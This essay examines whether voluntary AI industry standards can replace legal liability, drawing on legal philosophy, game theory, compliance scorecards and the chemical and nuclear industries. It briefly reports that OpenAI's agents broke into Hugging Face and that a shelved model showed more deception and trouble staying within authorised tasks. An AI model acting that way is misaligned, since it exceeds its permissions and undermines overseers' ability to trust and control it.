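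The legal philosopher Joseph Raz objected that Searle's distinction separates two ways of describing an act, not two types of rule. The same hand movement can be described as "pushing a piece of wood" or as "castling", and only the second description depends on the rules of chess. A developer might find this somewhat reassuring, since an industry rule does make it possible to describe a release as "compliant".

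When the rules of a practice give an act a new description, its other descriptions remain true. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare object to Rawls that punishment may need a practice to define it, but locking a man in a room does not, so one can still ask whether anybody ought to lock up this man. *Ethics for Adversaries* (Applbaum, 2000) applies the point to lawyers, politicians and business people. A broken promise is still a broken promise when it is called "nonperformance of a contract". Likewise, a "compliant release" can also be the release of an agent that its maker knew could reach a refrigeration pump.

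### What following the rules proves

The second premise sounds plausible because "properly" can mean two things. A chess player who moves his bishop while his opponent is having a heart attack may be following the rules of chess, but he is behaving appallingly. The argument depends on "properly" meaning "according to the rules of the game" in the second premise and "as one ought to behave toward everybody" in the conclusion.

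Rawls called it "entirely wrong" to infer from his essay that people are justified just because they abide by their society's practices. He was making a logical point about how one explains a move within a practice, and thought a person could be as radical as she liked about whether the practice should exist. He also suspected that practices define relatively few of the actions in moral life.

Applbaum's main example is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served Louis XVI, then executed him and each defeated faction of the Revolution with the same professional detachment. Sanson did his job well by its own standards. Applbaum concludes that the rules of a role are not guaranteed to be moral, and that institutions "ordinarily cannot mint moral permissions" to do what would otherwise be wrong.

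A game's rulebook doesn't fully settle even what the players owe one another. The Philosophers' Magazine contrasts golf with football. A golfer who secretly improves the position of his ball incurs two penalty strokes under the rules, but the other members will shun him and the club may well expel him. Footballers steal yards at throw-ins and tug shirts at corners, and nobody thinks much less of them. The rules of a game are therefore an odd model for deciding what a company owes to strangers.

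### Who has the last word

A defender of industry rules could argue that somebody has to make the final decision, without claiming that the rules are always right. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a game to explain this kind of finality. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), describes players who at first keep score themselves and usually agree. Then they appoint an official scorer whose rulings are final. The scorer may be mistaken, drunk or dishonest, and may record a run when the batsman never moved. That run counts, but it is still an error, because the scoring rule has not changed and the scorer's job is to apply it. If the score were whatever the scorer chose, people would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion".

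An industry body could be the final scorer of its own certificates. If it rules that an agent has passed, the agent has passed for membership purposes. But the body has no authority to decide whether the developer took reasonable care toward the warehouse worker, which is a separate question under a separate rule. A developer that writes its own framework, judges its own compliance and decides after the event what an ambiguous clause meant, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, comes uncomfortably close to scorer's discretion.

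Hart's distinction applies to courts too, since a supreme court's decision can be final and wrong. Lenta and Beck, in *A Sporting Dilemma and Its Jurisprudence*, compare judges with cricket umpires, whose decisions are also final despite the risk of error, bias and corruption. A developer can fairly complain that a jury may misunderstand a technical safeguard. The case for giving a court the final decision on the worker's claim is that neither side appointed the judge, and this holds even if the court knows less about engineering than the developer.

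Raz's theory of law explains why a court can take up that claim whatever the industry has decided. On his account, the officials of a legal system claim authority to regulate any kind of conduct and to control every other system of rules in their society. They also give legal force to some rules from elsewhere, such as contracts and the constitutions of clubs. Raz did not think that claiming this authority proves it is justified, and officials who claim authority over golf may sensibly leave it alone. But when a boxer owes nothing for a lawful punch, both the law and the rules of boxing permit it. Courts and legislatures decide how much a sport's rules count, so sport is weak support for the idea that an industry can use its own rules to escape a legal duty.

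### What makes a game's rules fair to its players

Courts and legislatures could still choose to treat AI development like a sport. Whether they should depends on whether AI development shares the features that make it reasonable to hold players to a game's rules.

Players usually choose to take part and can stop. A person who dislikes chatbots can avoid using them, but cannot easily avoid every bank, hospital and warehouse that uses an AI agent.

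Players are also exposed to their own rules. A rugby player who votes for rougher tackling will be on the receiving end of it next Saturday, which gives him a reason to vote carefully. A developer that votes for a cheaper safety test saves money, while much of the added risk falls on people outside the company. (Developers do share the risk of a catastrophe large enough to reach everyone. They don't share the profits from running it.)

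An accident in a game also harms few people. Boxing and rugby can kill, but a bad tackle injures one or two people on the pitch, while a fault in a widely used AI agent can cause the same accident in hundreds of buildings on the same day.

Finally, neither team in a serious match hires the referee. Under the certification schemes that LawAI criticises, developers hire their certifiers, so a strict certifier risks losing clients. Connecticut enacted a pilot scheme in spring 2026 under which a state department may approve up to five certifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not fully protect it. LawAI would rather require developers to buy liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money.

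Others agree that companies should not referee themselves but disagree about whether the referee should be public. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) favours independent standard-setters and auditors over a regulator that the White House controls. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* (Steele, 2026) argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

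### Five people with a complaint

How far the comparison with games holds depends on who is complaining about the developer.

| Person | Agreed to the industry's rules? | Able to leave? | What private rules could fairly settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developer | Yes, if it joined the scheme | Yes, at some commercial cost | Shared tests, notice periods, penalties between members |
| Employee | Agreed to a job, seldom to the standards | Only by giving up the job | Work procedures and discipline |
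| User | Accepted the terms of service | Usually | Permitted uses, refunds, minor faults |
| Business customer | Negotiated a contract | Yes, when the contract ends | Price, quality, financial losses between the two companies |
| Third party | No | No | Nothing about her claim |

A rival that joined a scheme and lost customers to a competitor that kept to the rules has the weakest complaint, like a team that lost a fair match. It may even have duties to the other members. Applbaum thinks the most promising defence of hard tactics between adversaries is the principle of fair play, under which people who willingly benefit from a cooperative scheme must carry their share of its burdens. A developer that used its rivals' warnings about escaping agents while hiding its own would break that principle. A company that never joined has not accepted those terms. Competition law limits what willing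 rivals may agree to, although *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that some Supreme Court opinions have been more lenient toward the professions.

Employees are less like players in a game than they seem. In *Smith v Baker* (1891), a man drilling rock in a railway cutting was hit by a stone that fell from a crane. He had known that the crane was swinging stones over his head, but the House of Lords held that by continuing to work he had not agreed to bear the risk of his employer's negligence. American employees usually cannot sue their employer for negligence over an injury at work, but they receive compensation without proving fault. Legislatures made that exchange, and employers' trade associations could not have made it on employees' behalf.

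Applbaum's distinction between expecting something and consenting to it is important for users. Voters may expect politicians to deceive them without having agreed to it. Anyone who uses a chatbot expects it to make mistakes, but few people who click "accept" think they are excusing the developer for carelessly injuring them. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital had made a patient sign away negligence claims before it would admit him. California's Supreme Court refused to enforce the agreement, largely because he needed the service and could not bargain over the terms. Many American courts do enforce such waivers for skydiving and other risky recreation. An AI companion might be closer to recreation, and an AI medical adviser closer to the hospital. English law is simpler because a business cannot use its terms to exclude liability to a consumer for death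 or injury caused by its negligence.

A business customer can protect itself better. Suppose it pays $300,000 a year for an agent and accepts a contract that limits the developer's liability for lost business to one year's fees. If a fault costs it $2 million in sales, it will normally bear $1.7 million of the loss, but it could have asked for a higher limit or bought insurance. The customer might also promise to repay any damages the developer has to pay to other people. That promise affects which company ends up paying, but it doesn't stop an injured person from suing either of them.

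No part of the comparison with a game applies to the warehouse worker, who is a third party. She did not join, cannot leave, took no part in writing the rules and may never have heard of the developer. Robert Nozick's classic 1974 argument answers an industry spokesman who might say that fair play obliges her to accept AI's risks because she benefits from it, perhaps through cheaper food. If your neighbours set up a public address system and you enjoy the broadcasts, they cannot then order you to spend a day running it. Applbaum's version of fair play likewise requires that people benefit willingly.

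A developer may expose the worker to some risk without her consent, up to the level that a legislature, judge or jury considers reasonable. Drivers likewise expose pedestrians to risk without their consent, but drivers do not write the traffic code by themselves. Pedestrians vote for the legislators who write it, and most drivers also walk.

### Doping and the problem of restraint

The comparison with sport is most useful for a different problem, in which rivals would all prefer to be careful but each would lose too much ground by being careful alone. A Lawfare article argues that competition between AI laboratories is producing a race to the bottom on safety, and cites a series of resignations by staff worried about it.

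Suppose two developers must each decide whether to spend three months testing a model. If both test, each earns 4 (in, say, hundreds of millions of dollars). If both skip the tests, accidents and lost trust leave each with 2. If only one skips them, it earns 5 by releasing first and the careful one earns nothing. Whatever the other does, each developer does better by skipping, since 5 is more than 4 and 2 is more than 0. They both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Now add a penalty *p* for skipping. Testing becomes the better choice in either case if

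5 − *p* < 4 and 2 − *p* < 0,

so any penalty above 2 is enough.

Athletes face much the same choice over drugs. A cyclist who would rather race clean may still dope if he believes the others do, and an effective ban frees him from that pressure. AI companies seem to see the appeal of a common rule. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing their planned standards body even before Amodei publicly called for coordination in September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*.

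Someone still has to penalize those who break the rules. According to Lawfare, every major frontier laboratory except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group with no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. Sport had a similar weakness when its governing bodies did most of their own policing, because catching a star damaged the event they were selling. After customs officers found a carload of drugs belonging to the Festina team just before the 1998 Tour de France, governments and the Olympic movement set up the World Anti-Doping Agency and agreed to share its costs. An outside body, the US Anti-Doping Agency, brought the case that stripped Lance Armstrong of his seven Tour titles in 2012.

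Government involvement doesn't guarantee fair enforcement either. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russia's security service helped swap athletes' urine samples because the state wanted medals. A government that strongly wanted its own companies to win an AI race might also enforce the rules poorly. The history of doping supports enforcement by someone who doesn't care who wins, which is at least as much an argument for outside enforcement as for self-regulation.

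Self-regulation is less promising for AI safety than for doping. Drugs mainly harm the athletes who take them and the clean rivals they beat, so athletes have their own reasons to want a ban. But if we change one number in the example, so that accidents hurt only strangers and two developers that both skip the tests earn 5 each, neither developer has any reason to want a common rule. They could agree to skip the tests without the warehouse worker having any say.

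## How well voluntary standards have protected the public

The warehouse worker in the ammonia example has no say in what AI companies agree among themselves, but the rules they adopt could still keep her safe. If developers made strict promises and kept them, few people would get hurt, and it would matter much less that courts treat those promises only as evidence. Researchers have tested how well voluntary rules achieve this in AI and in two older industries that can also injure bystanders.

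### Scores for the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 companies that made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Fifteen signed in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find faults, or ran a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They gave a point only if the company's own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

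| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The 16 companies scored 53% on average. They did worst on protecting unreleased model weights, where eleven scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, which cannot be right, because with eleven zeros and no score above two-thirds, the average could not exceed 21%.) They did best on labelling AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%, but half of them made no such content and got the points automatically. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared private safety information with the government.

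These scores measure disclosure more than safety. A company with excellent security would get no credit if it didn't describe it publicly, even though only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. The scoring could also be generous. Meta earned its point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes child exploitation harder to detect. Because the study had no comparison group, it cannot show whether signing changed companies' behaviour.

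Still, about 18 months after the first companies signed, outsiders had no better evidence than this. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report on what they did for each commitment, perhaps six months after signing. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't obviously give outsiders better evidence, since each company's audit reports go to a committee of its own board.

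### Frameworks that bend

Safety frameworks are more detailed than the 2023 commitments, but they leave companies a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn mainly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding for such a young field. But a company that matched its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so known methods could have closed much of the gap.

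All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for drastic steps like pausing development, and left unclear who would make the final decision. Because the researchers graded documents, they may have missed good practices that companies never wrote down and given credit for written ones that companies didn't follow. They finished before the White House accord. It promises the internal checks and board oversight that most frameworks lacked, but no limit on risk.

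Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. Two revisions show the pressure of competition. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, arguing that a pause by one company would achieve little if the others carried on. Both positions are understandable for a single company, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

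Companies have missed simpler promises too. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its safety report only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is a less clear case of a missed promise, because OpenAI conceded that its own rule was ambiguous.

### When OpenAI held back Astra

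OpenAI's response after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best evidence that a company's own standards can restrain it. The company paused some frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation and monitoring. It held back certain larger runs for longer, and restarted one on 28 August after setting stricter requirements.

OpenAI's tests of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, which its framework defines roughly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company had expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI released the model to a limited group on 3 September and reserved its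 most powerful cyber capabilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The new controls on such models included an alignment test that could block even internal use.

OpenAI then shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Giving up a flagship release was a real sacrifice for a company preparing to sell shares to the public, and nobody outside OpenAI is known to have ordered it.

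This is good evidence that internal standards can bind, but weaker evidence that they would do so without law. California had required OpenAI to follow its own framework since January, and the Federal Trade Commission had begun its investigation that summer. The stricter controls also came after the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's earlier rules had failed to prevent. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic was insisting in August that its safeguards were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Both companies may have been right about their own models, but outsiders had little way to check.

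Government officials caused some of the year's other delays. In June the White House ordered Anthropic to suspend use of its Fable and Mythos models over national security concerns. OpenAI agreed to a White House request to delay GPT-5.6 but said that such government access should not become the long-term default, according to DW.

### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

AI companies have made safety promises for only a few years, whereas chemical companies have a much longer record. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% over the decade to 1990. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices and called for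 continued reductions in pollution, but did not specify how large the reductions should be. Each company assessed its own progress, and the association expelled nobody for falling short during the 1990s.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme worked. They followed 3,606 American facilities from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that federal law requires factories to file. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and branch of the industry.

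Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and members then improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so the cautious conclusion is that membership did not help. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while other companies began to improve faster.

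King and Lenox suggest that membership in the programme made careless companies look like careful ones and let members point to it after an accident as proof that they had followed accepted practice. This defence is the use of a voluntary standard that AI developers would most like courts to accept, and in this programme it may have reduced the pressure to improve.

Companies chose whether to join, however, which complicates the comparison. If they joined because they expected trouble cutting their pollution, the programme would look worse than it was. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to remove this bias by looking at a company's other plants. Their working paper gives the example that if local pressure forced Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining would become cheaper for the whole company, including a plant in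 Louisiana that the pressure did not affect. Such changes help to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining.

"Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?" studied 3,278 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership in the Responsible Care programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside it. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the sample, so the increase offset nearly four years of decline. The method assumes that what a company learns at a plant in one state doesn't help its plants in other states, which may not be quite true. The working paper, which used a smaller sample, found no average improvement in pollution per employee, and found increases of 7–9% only in some calculations. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its size.

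The same researchers found a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69.3% reduction. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, estimated that it prevented only 0.66. Even the smaller estimate implied savings of $180 million a year.

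The difference probably arises because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. The company therefore has selfish reasons to follow good advice about explosions. If AI developers behave similarly, voluntary standards should do more to prevent the theft of a model's weights, which hurts the developer, than to protect a warehouse worker from an agent that somebody else is using.

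### Nuclear operators and their institute

American nuclear operators built a much tougher system. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and today every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it.

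INPO's teams, which include experts from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years. They watch operating crews handle simulated emergencies, inspect maintenance and score the plant from 1 to 5. The utility's chief executive hears the result in person. INPO spends about $110 million a year, mostly from members' dues, according to the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. INPO supplied the report's chapter about itself. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, called INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in an interview quoted in Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026).

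A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60% of the time. By 2010 the industry had spent three years above 90%, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The improvement is impressive, but it measures reliability, not accidents avoided. INPO's share of the credit is also uncertain, because every utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules after the accident. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, which neither INPO nor the NRC had caught in time.

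INPO has no legal authority, as GAO, Congress's auditor, pointed out in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). But the NRC's inspectors read INPO's reports, and the NRC can fine an operator or shut down its plant. King and Lenox quote the scholar Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They also describe two cases in which INPO showed the NRC its private assessment of a plant, and in one of them the NRC ordered a shutdown.

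Insurance gives operators a second reason to watch one another. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if one plant has a major accident, every operator must contribute to the compensation, in recent years up to about $158 million per reactor. As the blogger Reddy explains, this gives each operator a financial stake in the others' safety. INPO also sends its evaluations to the operators' collective insurer, which can reconsider a careless member's cover. Congress created part of this incentive through the Act, which also limits the industry's total liability.

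The system depends on secrecy. INPO told GAO that operators would be less candid if the public could read its reports, which is probably true. But in about a dozen cases over two years, the NRC did not publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately, so people living near the plants learned less. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices anyway. INPO's members are also supposed to keep its documents out of lawsuits. A judge can still order them to disclose a report, but an injured person has to know that the report exists before asking for it.

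A successful private programme can also reduce public oversight without any change in the law. In 1982 the NRC cut one type of special inspection from ten plants a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. GAO found no sign in 1991 that the NRC was relying on INPO instead of inspecting plants itself. In 2026, however, Nieh defended a plan for fewer inspections by saying that the industry's safety culture was extremely robust. Meanwhile, several reactor start-ups were hesitating to join INPO, and Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot scheme for new reactors was in INPO's supplier programme. If the NRC reduces inspections because established operators behave well, it may miss problems at new companies that behave differently.

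### Why one programme did better

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks compliance | Each company checks itself | Visiting teams of experts | Mostly each company, with outside auditors due under the accord |
| Who can punish a bad performer | The trade association, which expelled nobody | INPO can suspend it, and the NRC can fine it or close the plant | The European Commission and some states, within limits |
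| Do members pay for a rival's accident? | Only through damage to the industry's reputation | Yes, by law | Only through damage to the industry's reputation |

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who understand a company's performance and have no stake in flattering it. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later said that successful programmes face pressure from activists or the threat of regulation, have impartial checks, and give members a forum for changing the rules. Responsible Care moved in this direction after the early studies by making independent certification compulsory in 2005, as *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* notes, so its record in the 1990s should not count against every later version.

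AI companies could copy INPO's inspections more easily than the conditions that made them work. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed some of those conditions in a presentation: utilities mostly served separate regions, used almost identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect from one another. By contrast, a Google engineer who spent two weeks inspecting OpenAI's training methods would learn trade secrets worth billions of dollars. Inspectors would therefore have to come from outside the companies, where few people are qualified. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, which also draws lessons from aviation, is more hopeful that industry groups can apply developers' expertise to emerging risks. That seems reasonable for sharing warnings, where the companies have a common interest, but less so for grading each other.

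### The policy argument

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Juan Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, called the White House accord "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation, but added that it left other questions unanswered. One argument for self-regulation is speed. The accord's signatories agreed to hire auditors within about three months, while the FRONTIER Act has been in committee since July. Companies can also revise a private rule when a new model makes it obsolete. Bad laws also do harm, and RAND warns that overly strict security requirements could limit innovation and shut out small firms.

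Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, took the other side shortly before the companies signed. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he stresses the need to make AI laboratories decide in the public interest. Alex Pascal puts more weight on the courts, and told NPR that reducing harm would take robust legal liability as well as regulation. The Council on Foreign Relations published a narrower proposal, under which AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment but not for the process of defining "safe".

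The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, because Londoño does not present the accord as a complete answer and Wheeler wants more than self-regulation but does not ask to abolish it. The evidence favours Wheeler and Pascal on the narrower question of whether the public can rely on promises alone. Responsible Care's members did no better on pollution than companies outside it, and INPO had a regulator behind it from the start. Even OpenAI's restraint over Astra came when it had legal reasons to be careful. But Wheeler and Pascal's position assumes that the law works well, and for AI accidents it often may not.

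### What lawsuits do badly

Lawsuits are slow, as the Reavis family found. A verdict can compensate the victim and warn the industry, but it will probably concern a safeguard that engineers stopped using long ago. A good voluntary standard can change what companies do before the next release.

Some defendants cannot pay for all the harm they cause. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion could spend $100 million to remove a one in 1,000 chance of a $500 billion catastrophe. The precaution would save other people an expected $500 million, so it is well worth taking. But the developer can lose no more than its $20 billion, so its expected liability is only $20 million, and fear of a lawsuit will not persuade it to spend $100 million. Compulsory insurance would help up to the limit of the policy. Beyond that, a regulator, or an industry body with enough power over its members, has to require the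 precaution in advance.

Other claims may fail because the victims can't prove causation. A criminal might use one company's model to find a flaw in a hospital's network, a second company's model to write the attack, and free software to carry it out. The hospital's patients would have to prove that the attack would have failed if a particular developer had been more careful, and the records they need might be held by three companies and a criminal who is still at large. Industry rules on keeping logs and reporting misuse could make such claims easier to prove, which is one reason a developer might not want those rules.

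Liability can also discourage a company from testing for dangers, since a claimant can use its test reports against it. Negligence law partly corrects for this, because a jury can decide that a careful developer would have run a test the company skipped. But the claimant's lawyers would first have to work out which test was missing.

American aviation has a partial remedy. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless there was an accident or a crime. The regulator gives up a fine in return for information about near misses, and injured passengers can still sue the airline. A legislature could offer AI developers similar protection from regulatory fines for reporting what their tests find, without taking away the warehouse worker's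 claim.
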